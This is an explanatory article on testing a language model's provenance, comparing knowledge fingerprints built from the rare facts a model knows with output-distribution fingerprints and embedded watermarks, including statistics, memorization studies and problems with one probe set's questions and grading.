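# Identifying a language model by the rare facts it knows, compared with output-distribution fingerprints and embedded watermarks

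## What a provenance test has to decide

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Its provenance is whose weights its developer started with and whose outputs the developer trained it on. Developers do not always disclose this and sometimes misstate it, so researchers have built tests that try to infer it from the model's behaviour. A tester might compare which obscure facts two models get right and wrong, compare how often each gives a particular reply to a trivial prompt, or look for a secret mark that an owner planted.

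The question is pressing in late 2026. In September the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones at industrial scale, and Beijing called the accusation unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) where unofficial resellers offered well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check.

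### How developers make and sell a model

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. Training means adjusting these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, study it or train it further.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, which give it a broad base of information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights through further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes far less computing, so it is tempting to start from another firm's pretrained weights.

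Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights, and it can have a quite different size and design.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits per weight instead of 16. This makes the model smaller and usually faster, and may change its answers slightly.

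An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send prompts to a model on someone else's machines and get replies back. A customer who can reach the model only this way has black-box access, meaning they cannot see its weights. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, but many return only text, as Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough*. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

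### Five claims that people run together

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model, Heron, and a startup called Birch sells its own model, Wren. A critic who calls Wren "just Heron" could mean several things, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

The critic may be talking about whether an API serves the model it names. A customer who sends prompts to "Wren" sees only a name and a reply. Several resellers may stand between Birch and that customer, and any of them could save money by substituting a smaller model, an older version or a heavily quantized copy. To check, the customer needs a trusted deployment for comparison, usually the developer's own API. Bruckner's protocol is to collect answers from both, compute a distance between them, and accept the name if the distance falls below a threshold. A failure does not establish substitution, because an unstable service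 could also cause it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat unusual behaviour only as a sign that an endpoint does not reproduce the official model. They claim evidence of substitution only when the answers match another specific model, and even then they say the match supports the identification without proving it. A pass may not hold for long either, because a reseller can reroute its traffic the next day.

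Lineage is descent of weights, as when Birch made Wren by training Heron's weights further. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) takes this as its main case, using the example of a startup that downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have pretrained it from scratch. In 2024 the team behind Llama3-V withdrew the model after acknowledging that they had derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution (Xu, Yue and colleagues, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, 2025). *Stemma* (2026), which presents another provenance test, defines lineage a little more broadly, treating two models as related if they are the same underlying model or linked by derivation, even when their operators deploy them in different configurations. Most similarity scores are the same whichever model the tester puts first, so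 the tester also needs release dates or records to tell which of two related models is the parent.

The distillation claim is that Birch trained Wren on Heron's outputs. Wren might then share Heron's habits, and even some of its mistakes, without containing any of its weights. The legal position also differs, because distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), though a developer's terms may forbid it. OpenAI, for example, prohibits customers from using its API to create competing models, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). Something close to distillation can also happen unintentionally, when generated text is posted on the web and ends up in another developer's training data.

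Ownership, the claim that Wren belongs to Alder, is partly a legal question, so no behavioural test can fully settle it. If Heron's licence lets anyone build on its weights, Wren can descend from Heron without Birch having done anything wrong. A test can sometimes show that a model carries a mark Alder put there, or that it is Alder's own model under another name. The owner's confirmation can make such a test unnecessary. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to the sharing site Hugging Face. According to Xu and colleagues, the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner.

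Finally, someone may claim that a piece of text came from Heron, and the tester may have no model to query. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, distinguish this case from the one where the tester can query the suspect model, and point out that it is strictly harder. A tester who can query the model can also get text from it, and so has everything a tester with only text has, plus access to the model.

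One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose Birch pretrained Wren from scratch and then post-trained it on half a million replies from Heron. The distillation claim is true, but the lineage claim is false. Alder does not own Wren, though it may have a complaint about how Birch used the replies. A reseller now advertises Wren but sends its customers' prompts to a quantized copy of Heron, so the service claim is false. One customer posts a reply online as "written by Wren", but it came from Heron.

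Alternatively, Birch might have started from Heron's weights and post-trained them on its own customers' chat logs. The lineage claim would then be true and the distillation claim false. In both cases, Wren's answers would probably resemble Heron's more than an unrelated model's would, so a tester who measured only the resemblance could not tell which had happened.

### Three kinds of evidence

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls the rare facts a model knows its knowledge fingerprint. To compare two models, a tester asks both a few hundred obscure questions, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist, and checks which ones each model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Shared wrong answers are also evidence, because two models are unlikely to give the same false date by chance. The test needs only black-box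 access to both models and their plain-text replies, and neither owner has to prepare anything before release.

Li describes this test as training-free, meaning that the tester does not train or otherwise modify the models under test. The term does not indicate how much computing the test needs. Kuditipudi and colleagues use a related term, "noninvasive", for tests that don't require the owner to have altered the model or its training data beforehand. A noninvasive test can still involve a good deal of training. One of theirs leaves the suspect's model alone but repeats the last part of the owner's training run several times.

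An output-distribution fingerprint records how often a model gives each of its possible replies. Bruckner repeatedly asks models to "name a random number between 1 and 100" and counts the answers. Each model favors some numbers over others, and this pattern helps to identify it. Nikolić and colleagues instead send two models the same random prompts and measure how often they produce the same next token. Both methods need only black-box access. Some others need more access to one of the models. *Stemma*, for example, requires the source model's logits (the raw scores from which it computes next-token probabilities) but only text from the suspect. Output-distribution fingerprints don't require the owner to act before release either, but a tester who wants to check a named model needs a trustworthy copy or API to compare against.

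Unlike rare facts and output distributions, embedded marks have to be added deliberately. An embedded fingerprint is a secret prompt and response that the owner trains into the model before releasing it. If a suspect model later gives that response to that prompt, the owner has grounds to claim it. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator's software adds to the text as the model chooses its tokens. Checking for the fingerprint requires the secret prompt and black-box access to the suspect model, while checking for the watermark requires only the text and the secret key. But anyone who holds the weights can generate text with their own software and omit the watermark, which is why Kuditipudi and colleagues set watermarks aside for their problem. A customer who wants to audit a reseller can use neither mark unless the model's owner helps.

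Xu and colleagues call fingerprints that need no such preparation "intrinsic" and marks that the owner adds to the model "invasive". Their intrinsic group also includes fingerprints that a tester reads directly from the weights, which requires more than black-box access.

### Errors, null models and p-values

A provenance test can wrongly link two unrelated models (a false positive) or miss a link that exists (a false negative). Nikolić and colleagues explain that a false positive may lead a company to start legal action, or to withdraw and retrain a model that was fine, while a false negative leaves a problematic model in use. A tester can nearly always reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold at which a resemblance counts as a match, but doing so increases the other kind.

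The right threshold depends on how similar unrelated models are, and they can be very similar because they learn from much the same web pages. Kuditipudi and colleagues found cases where models trained independently on similar data behaved more like each other than a model and its descendant did. A tester therefore can't interpret a raw figure such as "the two agree on 38% of prompts" without a null model, which describes how similar two unrelated models would look.

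Suppose Heron and Wren give the same answer to 38 of 100 prompts. The tester runs the same prompts on 99 pairs of models known to be unrelated. Most of these pairs agree on 15 to 35 prompts, but two agree on 38 or more. If Heron and Wren are also unrelated, they are a 100th pair of the same kind, and three of the 100 pairs, counting theirs, agree on 38 or more. The p-value is the probability of agreement at least this high if the two models are unrelated, which here is 3/100, or 0.03.

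If the tester decided in advance to call a match at p-values of 0.05 or below, Heron and Wren count as a match. That rule wrongly links about 5% of unrelated pairs, which is its false positive rate. With a stricter cut-off of 0.01, they would not match. No pair can score below 0.01 on this test, however alike the two models are, because the smallest possible p-value with 99 controls is 1/100.

To measure the false negative rate, the tester needs different data, called known-provenance controls, which are pairs of models whose relation is publicly documented. If the tester runs 40 pairs documented as related and 32 meet the test's threshold, the false negative rate is 8/40, or 20%.

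A p-value of 0.03 means that unrelated models would produce a result at least this extreme 3% of the time, but people often misread it as a 3% chance that the models are unrelated. If a tester screens 1,000 pairs of which only 10 are related, a test with a 0.05 cut-off flags about 8 of the 10, along with about 50 of the 990 unrelated pairs. Roughly one flag in seven is correct. That share is the test's precision, and the share of related pairs it finds (8 in 10) is its recall. Nikolić and colleagues report 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall on collections of public models. The precision would be lower in a population where related pairs were scarcer.

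All of this depends on the null model, which can be obtained in more than one way. Nikolić and colleagues use control models, chosen to resemble the alleged parent in purpose and ability, and require the suspect model to be significantly closer to the alleged parent than to any of them. This works with any model a tester can query, but its reliability depends on the choice of controls. If the controls happen to be unusually unlike the alleged parent, an innocent resemblance will look like evidence of derivation.

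Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the random order of the owner's training examples. Developers normally shuffle these examples, and a model tends to memorize the later ones best. A descendant of the owner's model should therefore predict later examples better than earlier ones. An independent model should show no such trend, even if its developer used the same data, because the owner's order was random. The researchers tested two models trained on nearly the same text, and only the one whose training order they were using showed the trend. On more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of open models, the p-values were around one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases. However, the tester needs the order of the training examples, which outsiders rarely have.

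Even a p-value that small rejects only the null hypothesis. If the null is "Wren is independent of Alder's training run", copied weights would violate it, and in principle so would training on Heron's outputs, but the p-value does not distinguish between them. A large p-value is even weaker as evidence of innocence, because heavy post-training can weaken a real resemblance until the test no longer detects it. Nikolić and colleagues and *Stemma* also both assume that the suspect has not deliberately tried to hide the connection.

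## Why rare facts can identify a model

A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, but it can't work out the founding year of a small museum. To give the correct year, it must have stored it in its weights or made a lucky guess.

Li calls facts of this kind incompressible, though a model can usually narrow them down a little. If a museum was founded between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible years, and specifying one takes about 9 bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so 9 bits can distinguish 512 cases. A model has a finite number of weights, so it can store only so many facts like this, and its knowledge fingerprint depends on which ones it stores.

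### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the limit with invented people. (This is a different Li from the author of the knowledge probes.) They wrote biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, nearly all chosen at random. Storing one university out of 300 takes about 8 bits, and storing a birth date takes about 16. The city of work takes no extra bits because the employer determines it.

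They then trained models from scratch on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must be holding. The models held about 2 bits per parameter (roughly, one weight) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

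Real training data is much messier than this. When the researchers mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared only 100 times, but by a factor of just 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by a different method. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They measured memorization as the total information in the strings minus the information still needed to reconstruct them with the model's help. As they added strings, this quantity rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million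 bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a commercial model is an extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later used a similar approach with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, which it describes as an amount the models achieved, not an upper limit. The often-quoted range of 2 to 3.6 bits therefore depends a good deal on the set-up. In all three studies, though, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

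Even at the highest figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store only a small fraction of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 training tokens.

### Which facts a model stores

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

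Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents, which is good evidence that those documents had enabled the first model to answer them.

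These models are now several generations old, but newer ones show the same link. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 recent models on facts from little-read web pages and found that they failed less often when more pages supported a fact.

The number of mentions is not the same as fame. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists and compared how often the models recognised each person with how often other researchers cited that person's work. The rank correlation was 0.575, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Citations and the h-index, another measure of academic impact, together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition.

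No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%. Many with more than 10,000 citations were still below 25%, although the citation database had wrongly credited a few of them with the work of namesakes. Researchers associated with a widely used software tool or a Wikipedia page had rates of at least 86%, however often they were cited. At similar citation counts, models recognised people with uniquely spelled names about twice as often as people with common East Asian names.

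Li explains this by "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the particular fact about the right name in a form the model can retrieve. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. For the most prominent entities in Li's test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about years. For obscure entities, the gap was four percentage points. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Li could not count mentions directly and inferred their role from proxies such as citations and page views.

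### Why common facts are little use

If a model mostly stores the facts that appear most often in its training data, it stores nearly every fact above a rough frequency cutoff and very few below it. A larger model can store more facts, so its cutoff is lower. Across 93 open-weight models, Li found that a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy.

Facts that nearly every model knows are of little use for telling models apart. Suppose 99% of models know the capital of France. If unrelated models' knowledge is independent, two of them will both know it about 98% of the time, so a match is almost no evidence that two models are related. If only half of models know a fact, two unrelated models will both know it about 25% of the time, so a match is stronger evidence.

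But a fact can be too rare. If hardly any model knows it, two unrelated models will nearly always agree because neither knows it. The useful facts are near the cutoff between what models of similar ability know and what they don't, because those models differ on them. These facts become more obscure as models grow.

Pan and colleagues illustrate how obscure a tester's questions now have to be. They say in their introduction, but did not measure, that the best models increasingly give the same answers to common questions. Their 1,094 questions came from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, and were about facts on which sources disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The model had to give both versions of each fact from memory.

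The three strongest models failed completely on only 2 to 3% of the questions, while the weakest failed on 81%. So knowing some version of such a fact separates strong models from weak ones, but hardly separates the strong models from each other. (An obscure web page may be about a very famous person.) Recalling both versions was much harder. Kimi K3 did best, recalling both on 52.4% of the questions, but at least one of the 32 models did so on 81.2%. This suggests that the models are missing different facts. Some of the increase is probably luck, though, because a single model would also do better with 32 attempts than with one.

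### What makes two models' rare facts differ

A knowledge fingerprint can identify a model only if something besides the model's size and how often facts appear in its training data affects which facts it knows. Otherwise, two models of the same size with similar training data would know the same facts, and the fingerprint would reveal little beyond a model's size.

Differences in training data could explain why models know different rare facts, although developers' datasets are surprisingly alike. Kandpal and colleagues compared five datasets and found that they ranked trivia questions by number of relevant documents in almost the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so unrelated models should share many facts. However, most of these questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Chance matters more for a fact that appears on only a handful of pages, because one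 developer's crawler or filter may miss most of them.

The design of the model also matters, again mainly for rare facts. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, all the designs that Allen-Zhu and Li tried stored about the same amount. At 100 appearances, GPT-2's design stored 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs. Even a direct copy of a model may lose facts if it is quantized. Quantizing Allen-Zhu and Li's models to 8 bits did not reduce their capacity, but quantizing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

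The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues also depends on the order of training, because it relies on models remembering later examples better. An older study, *Pythia* (2023), found that the passages a 12-billion-parameter model could recite were spread evenly through its training, but the two results are compatible. Reciting a passage word for word is all or nothing, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues look for a slight trend in probability over many examples.

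Unlike those two studies, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that tested a model with questions about facts. The researchers taught the model one new fact, then ten others, and then asked it about the first. It answered better when they taught the later facts through varied examples than when they repeated a statement of each one. Sometimes the model could no longer answer any question about the first fact but still gave the original sentence stating it a higher probability than before it learned the fact. Further training can therefore change a knowledge fingerprint while leaving a trace of the old fact in the weights.

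The last source of difference is chance. A number called the random seed determines a training run's random initial weights and, usually, the shuffled order of its data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether chance alone makes models distinguishable. They trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed. They had each model continue a million snippets of web text, and trained a classifier to tell which model had written a given passage.

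The classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A simpler one that used only word frequencies was right 44.5% of the time. When the models differed only in their starting weights, accuracy was 38 to 40%, so the order of the data seems to have contributed more. On six publicly available models from different developers, the first classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

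The seed therefore has a real but small effect. The effect shrank as the researchers extended training to a trillion tokens, so it may be even smaller in commercial models, which train for longer. More importantly, the experiment measured the style of generated text, not knowledge of facts, and two models that use "however" at different rates could still know exactly the same museums.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. Total scores on multiple-choice questions barely depended on the seed, but individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that models with different seeds come to make similar predictions for common tokens, but that their predictions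 for rare tokens end up less alike than they were at the start of training.

The third, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), concerns passages that researchers removed from the training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters five times on the remaining data. After each run, the model could still complete about the same number of the removed passages, but apart from a recurring core, the passages differed from run to run.

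All this suggests that chance affects rare knowledge more than common knowledge. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model several times with different seeds and asking each copy the same obscure questions. None of these four studies did so, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. If the copies shared few rare facts, a strong match between Heron and Wren would be hard to explain without copying, but if the copies shared most of them, the match might mean only that Alder and Birch had used similar data.

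### Why shared errors are better evidence of copying

Two models can give the same correct answer because both learned it from the web, but a false answer often has no such common source.

Suppose two models, Heron and Wren, both correctly date a museum to 1931. If 60% of comparable models give the right date, Wren would have a 60% chance of doing so even if it were unrelated to Heron. If Wren descends from Heron, the chance might be 90%. The match is then 1.5 times as likely with descent as without it, so it is weak evidence that the two are related.

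Now suppose that both models give the same wrong date, 1913, for another museum. An unrelated model that got the date wrong could have given any of 50 plausible years, so the chance of it giving 1913 is about 2%. If a descendant repeats its parent's mistake 40% of the time, the match is 20 times as likely between parent and descendant as between unrelated models. With these invented numbers, one shared false date is about as strong evidence of descent as seven shared true ones.

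Dates are especially good for identifying a model, because a model that doesn't know a year can always produce a plausible one. In Li's test, models answered 37% to 47% of questions about years incorrectly, but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Li's hallucination similarity score relies on this reasoning. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

When two models both get a fact wrong, their errors can suggest copying only if they give the same wrong answer. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared what several models know about the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and found that a GPT model and a Llama model both gave an incorrect date of birth, but it doesn't mention whether they gave the same date. Even if they did, a tester would still want to know whether that date appears on the web, since both models could have learned it from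 the same mistaken page. Unrelated models do share some errors, so a tester has to measure how often this happens rather than assume a rate of 2%.

Courts and scholars used this kind of reasoning long before language models existed. Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in Kansas, put some fictitious entries in its directory to catch copiers. Feist Publications, which produced a directory for a larger area, took listings from it without permission. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), 1,309 of Feist's listings were identical to Rural's, and four of these were fictitious. Anyone who collected the same names and numbers independently could have produced the other 1,305. Feist won despite the proof of copying, because the Court held that the listings were not original enough for copyright to protect them.

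Rural planted its errors deliberately, which makes them more like an embedded fingerprint. Editors of ancient texts work with accidental errors, which medieval scribes made and later scribes copied. If two manuscripts share a mistake that two scribes would be unlikely to make independently, then one probably derives from the other, or both derive from a lost copy that contained it. Shared correct wording is weaker evidence, because both manuscripts may just preserve the original. Paul Maas set out the rules in *Textual Criticism*, first published in German in 1927. Easy mistakes, such as skipping from one word to the same word a line below, are also weak evidence because any scribe might make them. The equivalent for a language model might be guessing 1900 for an unknown date.

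The method is also less reliable when a scribe mixed readings from several manuscripts, and training a model on the outputs of several others creates much the same problem. As with any other resemblance between models, a shared error alone isn't enough to distinguish lineage from distillation.

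## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

To use rare facts as evidence, a tester needs questions that models of similar ability answer differently, a correct answer to each, and a consistent way to mark the replies. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, first published in April 2026 and later revised, are a public set of 1,400 such questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each.

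Larger models know more rare facts, so Li built the set to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. The estimates are very rough. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. When Li deducted a mark for each wrong answer, it was either 4.9 or 1.5 trillion, depending on whether a tier's score could fall below zero. The fingerprint comparison reuses the questions, and some of the choices that suit measuring size are a poor fit for comparing two models.

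### Where the questions come from

| Source | Questions | In tiers 5 and 6 | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 401 | 0 | Who composed the Enigma Variations? (tier 2) | Edward Elgar |
| Wikidata | 557 | 241 | In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded? (tier 5) | 1810 |
| Researcher records | 345 | 159 | What is Jeffrey Helt's field within computer science? Name a paper, system, institution or co-author too. (tier 6, shortened) | Distributed systems, plus one matching item |
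| Written by hand or kept from earlier versions | 97 | 0 | Who was the first Prime Minister of India? (tier 2) | Jawaharlal Nehru |

GPT-5 wrote candidate questions in batches of 50, rotating through eight regions and six subjects. About 82% of the questions fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt specified, because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know.

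For harder questions, Li sampled universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and places from Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers maintain, using Wikipedia page views as a guide to obscurity. Li took the names of computer scientists from two catalogues of research, DBLP and OpenAlex. The scientists intended for the hardest tier had only 10 to 50 citations.

The fingerprint uses only tiers 5 and 6, which contain 400 questions. All of them come from these databases, so none reflects what GPT-5 happened to know. The easier tiers would add little for large models, since most models answer over 98% of tiers 1 and 2 correctly. The best model answers only 28% of tier 7 correctly.

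Tiers 5 and 6 are too hard for small models, though. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3% of tier 5 and 1% of tier 6 correctly, or about eight questions out of 400, so two models of that size can hardly share enough correct answers to compare. Tiers 3 and 4, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% and 26%, would work better.

Li also removed candidate questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as a chemical naming convention, and excluded machine-learning researchers, whose work is probably over-represented in training data. To avoid confusing people who share a name, Li dropped two-character Chinese names and names with only an initial for the given name. The Wikidata questions include an extra detail, such as "in York County, Maine", to identify the place or institution.

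At one stage, every Wikidata question in tiers 6 and 7 asked for a founding date. Li replaced about half of them with questions about film directors, river mouths, mountains and other subjects. The change gives a broader measure of knowledge, but it may weaken the fingerprint. A mountain has fewer plausible countries than a museum has plausible founding years, so two unrelated models are more likely to make the same wrong guess about the mountain.

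### How six models set the difficulty

Page views only help find candidates. To assign the tiers, Li put each question to six "landmark" models of increasing ability. In order, they are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B, then Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion parameters) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A question's tier is the number of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answers correctly. If a stronger landmark gets a question wrong that a weaker one got right, Li drops the question, since this often means its answer is ambiguous. About 15% of candidates failed this check.

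When Li sorted the questions into tiers, Kimi K2.5 answered every tier 5 question correctly and Qwen 3 235B answered none correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every tier 6 question correctly and Kimi K2.5 answered none correctly. This biases any comparison that involves these models or their relatives.

The effect is greatest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the main evaluation it answered 97% of tier 5 and 94% of tier 6 correctly, or about 382 of the 400 questions. Nearly every question another model answers correctly will be among those 382, whether or not the two models are related. Lift is the number of facts both models know divided by the number expected by chance, so it can't rise much above 400/382, or 1.05. Gemini also gave only about six wrong answers, and Li usually requires at least ten questions that both models got wrong before interpreting their errors. These questions therefore can't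 be used to tell whether another model is related to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kimi K2.5 knows most of tier 5 and little of tier 6, partly because Li defined the tiers that way. A close relative will tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the two models will seem more alike than they would on questions chosen independently. The selection exaggerates the similarity between their wrong answers less, because it required Kimi K2.5 to fail the tier 6 questions but not to give any particular wrong answer.

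Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main size estimates because of this bias, but the fingerprint tables still include Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Someone investigating whether Wren descends from Heron should use a panel of models unrelated to either to select the questions.

### Marking the replies

Gemini 3 Flash Preview acts as the judge, comparing each reply with the stored answer and marking it correct, wrong or a refusal. Li estimates from a manual check that it misgrades 0.1% to 0.2% of replies, or less than one per model on 400 questions.

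Questions about researchers are harder to mark. A model that knows nothing about a researcher can still guess a popular field, such as computer architecture, and will sometimes be right. Li therefore gives full marks only if the model names both the right field and an item from the researcher's record, such as a co-author, employer or paper. The right field alone normally earns half a mark.

Half marks are fine for a total score, but to count the facts two models share, a tester has to decide, yes or no, whether each model knows each fact. Counting half marks as knowledge lets lucky guesses into the fingerprint, while excluding them may make a model that gives brief answers seem to know less than a wordier version of itself.

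Refusals are a bigger problem because they leave no answer to compare with other models' answers. A wrong answer scores zero in the size estimates, just as a refusal does, but it can still match another model's wrong answer.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Across tiers 5 and 6, Sonnet 4 gave only about eight wrong answers, compared with about 140 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both Claude models gave wrong answers to only four of the same questions, too few to judge whether the models are related. Li considers it plausible that Sonnet 4 still knows many of the facts it declined to give, but points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers don't prove this.

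The wording of the questions encourages some of these refusals, because each question about a researcher tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. That makes sense when measuring knowledge, but it discourages the wrong guesses that would be the best evidence of copying. A tester interested only in provenance could ask for a best guess instead.

Refusals are weak evidence of a model's identity. Refusal rates vary between developers, but they can also change greatly between generations of one developer's models. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 didn't know an answer, it guessed 98–99% of the time, while the smallest GPT-5 models, also from OpenAI, guessed only 3–4% of the time. Refusal also depends heavily on post-training, so two models may decline the same questions only because they were similarly trained to be cautious.

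Anyone who reuses published results should check how refusals were scored. AIMS's *IKP*, a Stanford lab's listing of the dataset, includes results for individual questions but records every reply as 1 or 0 and counts refusals as incorrect. These scores are enough to see which facts two models both know, but a tester needs the replies themselves to see whether the models made the same mistakes.

### Reasoning mode and repeated runs

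Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can change the fingerprint a great deal even though the weights are the same. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning. On average, reasoning raised the overall score by only 2.3 percentage points, but the changes for individual models ranged from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 17.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose the most. Its scores imply that it knew the answers to about 100 of the 400 fingerprint questions without reasoning and about 260 with it. Even if all 100 were among the 260, the Jaccard similarity (J), the number of facts both versions know divided by the number at least one knows, would be only 100/260, or 0.38. Li reports a J of 0.56 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. One model tested in two modes could therefore have a lower J than two models from different developers.

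Reasoning can also make a model more cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tier 5 score fell from 77% to 48% when it used reasoning, mostly because it refused more often. A tester should therefore use the same mode for both models, or test both modes and report the results separately.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Li asked each question once at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable token at every step. Even then, replies can vary because of how the provider groups requests or quantizes the model. This variation should have little effect on the total score over 1,400 questions, but it matters more for a fingerprint, which depends on the individual answers.

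The landmark models' scores give a rough idea of how much answers can change. Kimi K2.5 failed every tier 6 question when Li sorted them but later scored 21% on that tier. Qwen 3 235B should have scored zero on tier 5 but scored 19%. Half marks, different settings or later edits to the questions may explain some of this, and Li ran no repeated evaluations that would isolate the variation.

A careful tester would ask each model every question several times and compare its answers across runs. If two runs of Heron share only 80% of their correct answers, the tester shouldn't expect Heron and a model derived from it to share 95%.

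### Mistakes in the answer key and shared names

A wrong answer in the key can make two unrelated models appear to share a hallucination. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, but Li found that Wikipedia gives 2017. If the key uses 2015 and two models both answer 2017, the judge marks both wrong, and their matching answers look like evidence of copying, even though the models may have learned the correct date independently.

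Li found several errors of this kind. Wikidata credited a sculpture by Giacometti to the foundry that cast it. Only about a quarter of its entries for company headquarters passed a check against the web, and most of the rest failed because the company had moved. After this review, Li corrected a few answers, rewrote 64 questions for clarity and replaced another 51.

The questions with corrected answers all moved from tier 7 to tier 5, since some landmark models had already given the right answers. Errors in the key collect in the hardest tiers because the tiers measure how often models disagree with the key, even when the key is wrong.

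Shared names cause the same problem. One early question asked when Putnam was founded, meaning the town in Connecticut, but a model might reasonably think of Putnam County in Florida. If Heron and Wren both give the correct year for the county, the judge marks both wrong, and their replies match even though neither model invented anything or copied from the other. The same can happen when a little-known researcher has a famous namesake. For 16 of the names in tier 7, Li found that there was no such computer scientist, because the OpenAlex profile belonged to a chemist, a virologist or someone else in another field.

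Li's first round of checks missed some of these problems. Two outside reviewers, who use the names Sturb and LawrenceC, examined the original version and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. These included 86 of the 345 questions about researchers (24.9%), flagged because at least two researchers with the name in the question had 50 or more citations each. The reviewers also found that the scoring code did not match the paper's description of it. Li accepted the criticism and replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, with no internal or outside review before release.

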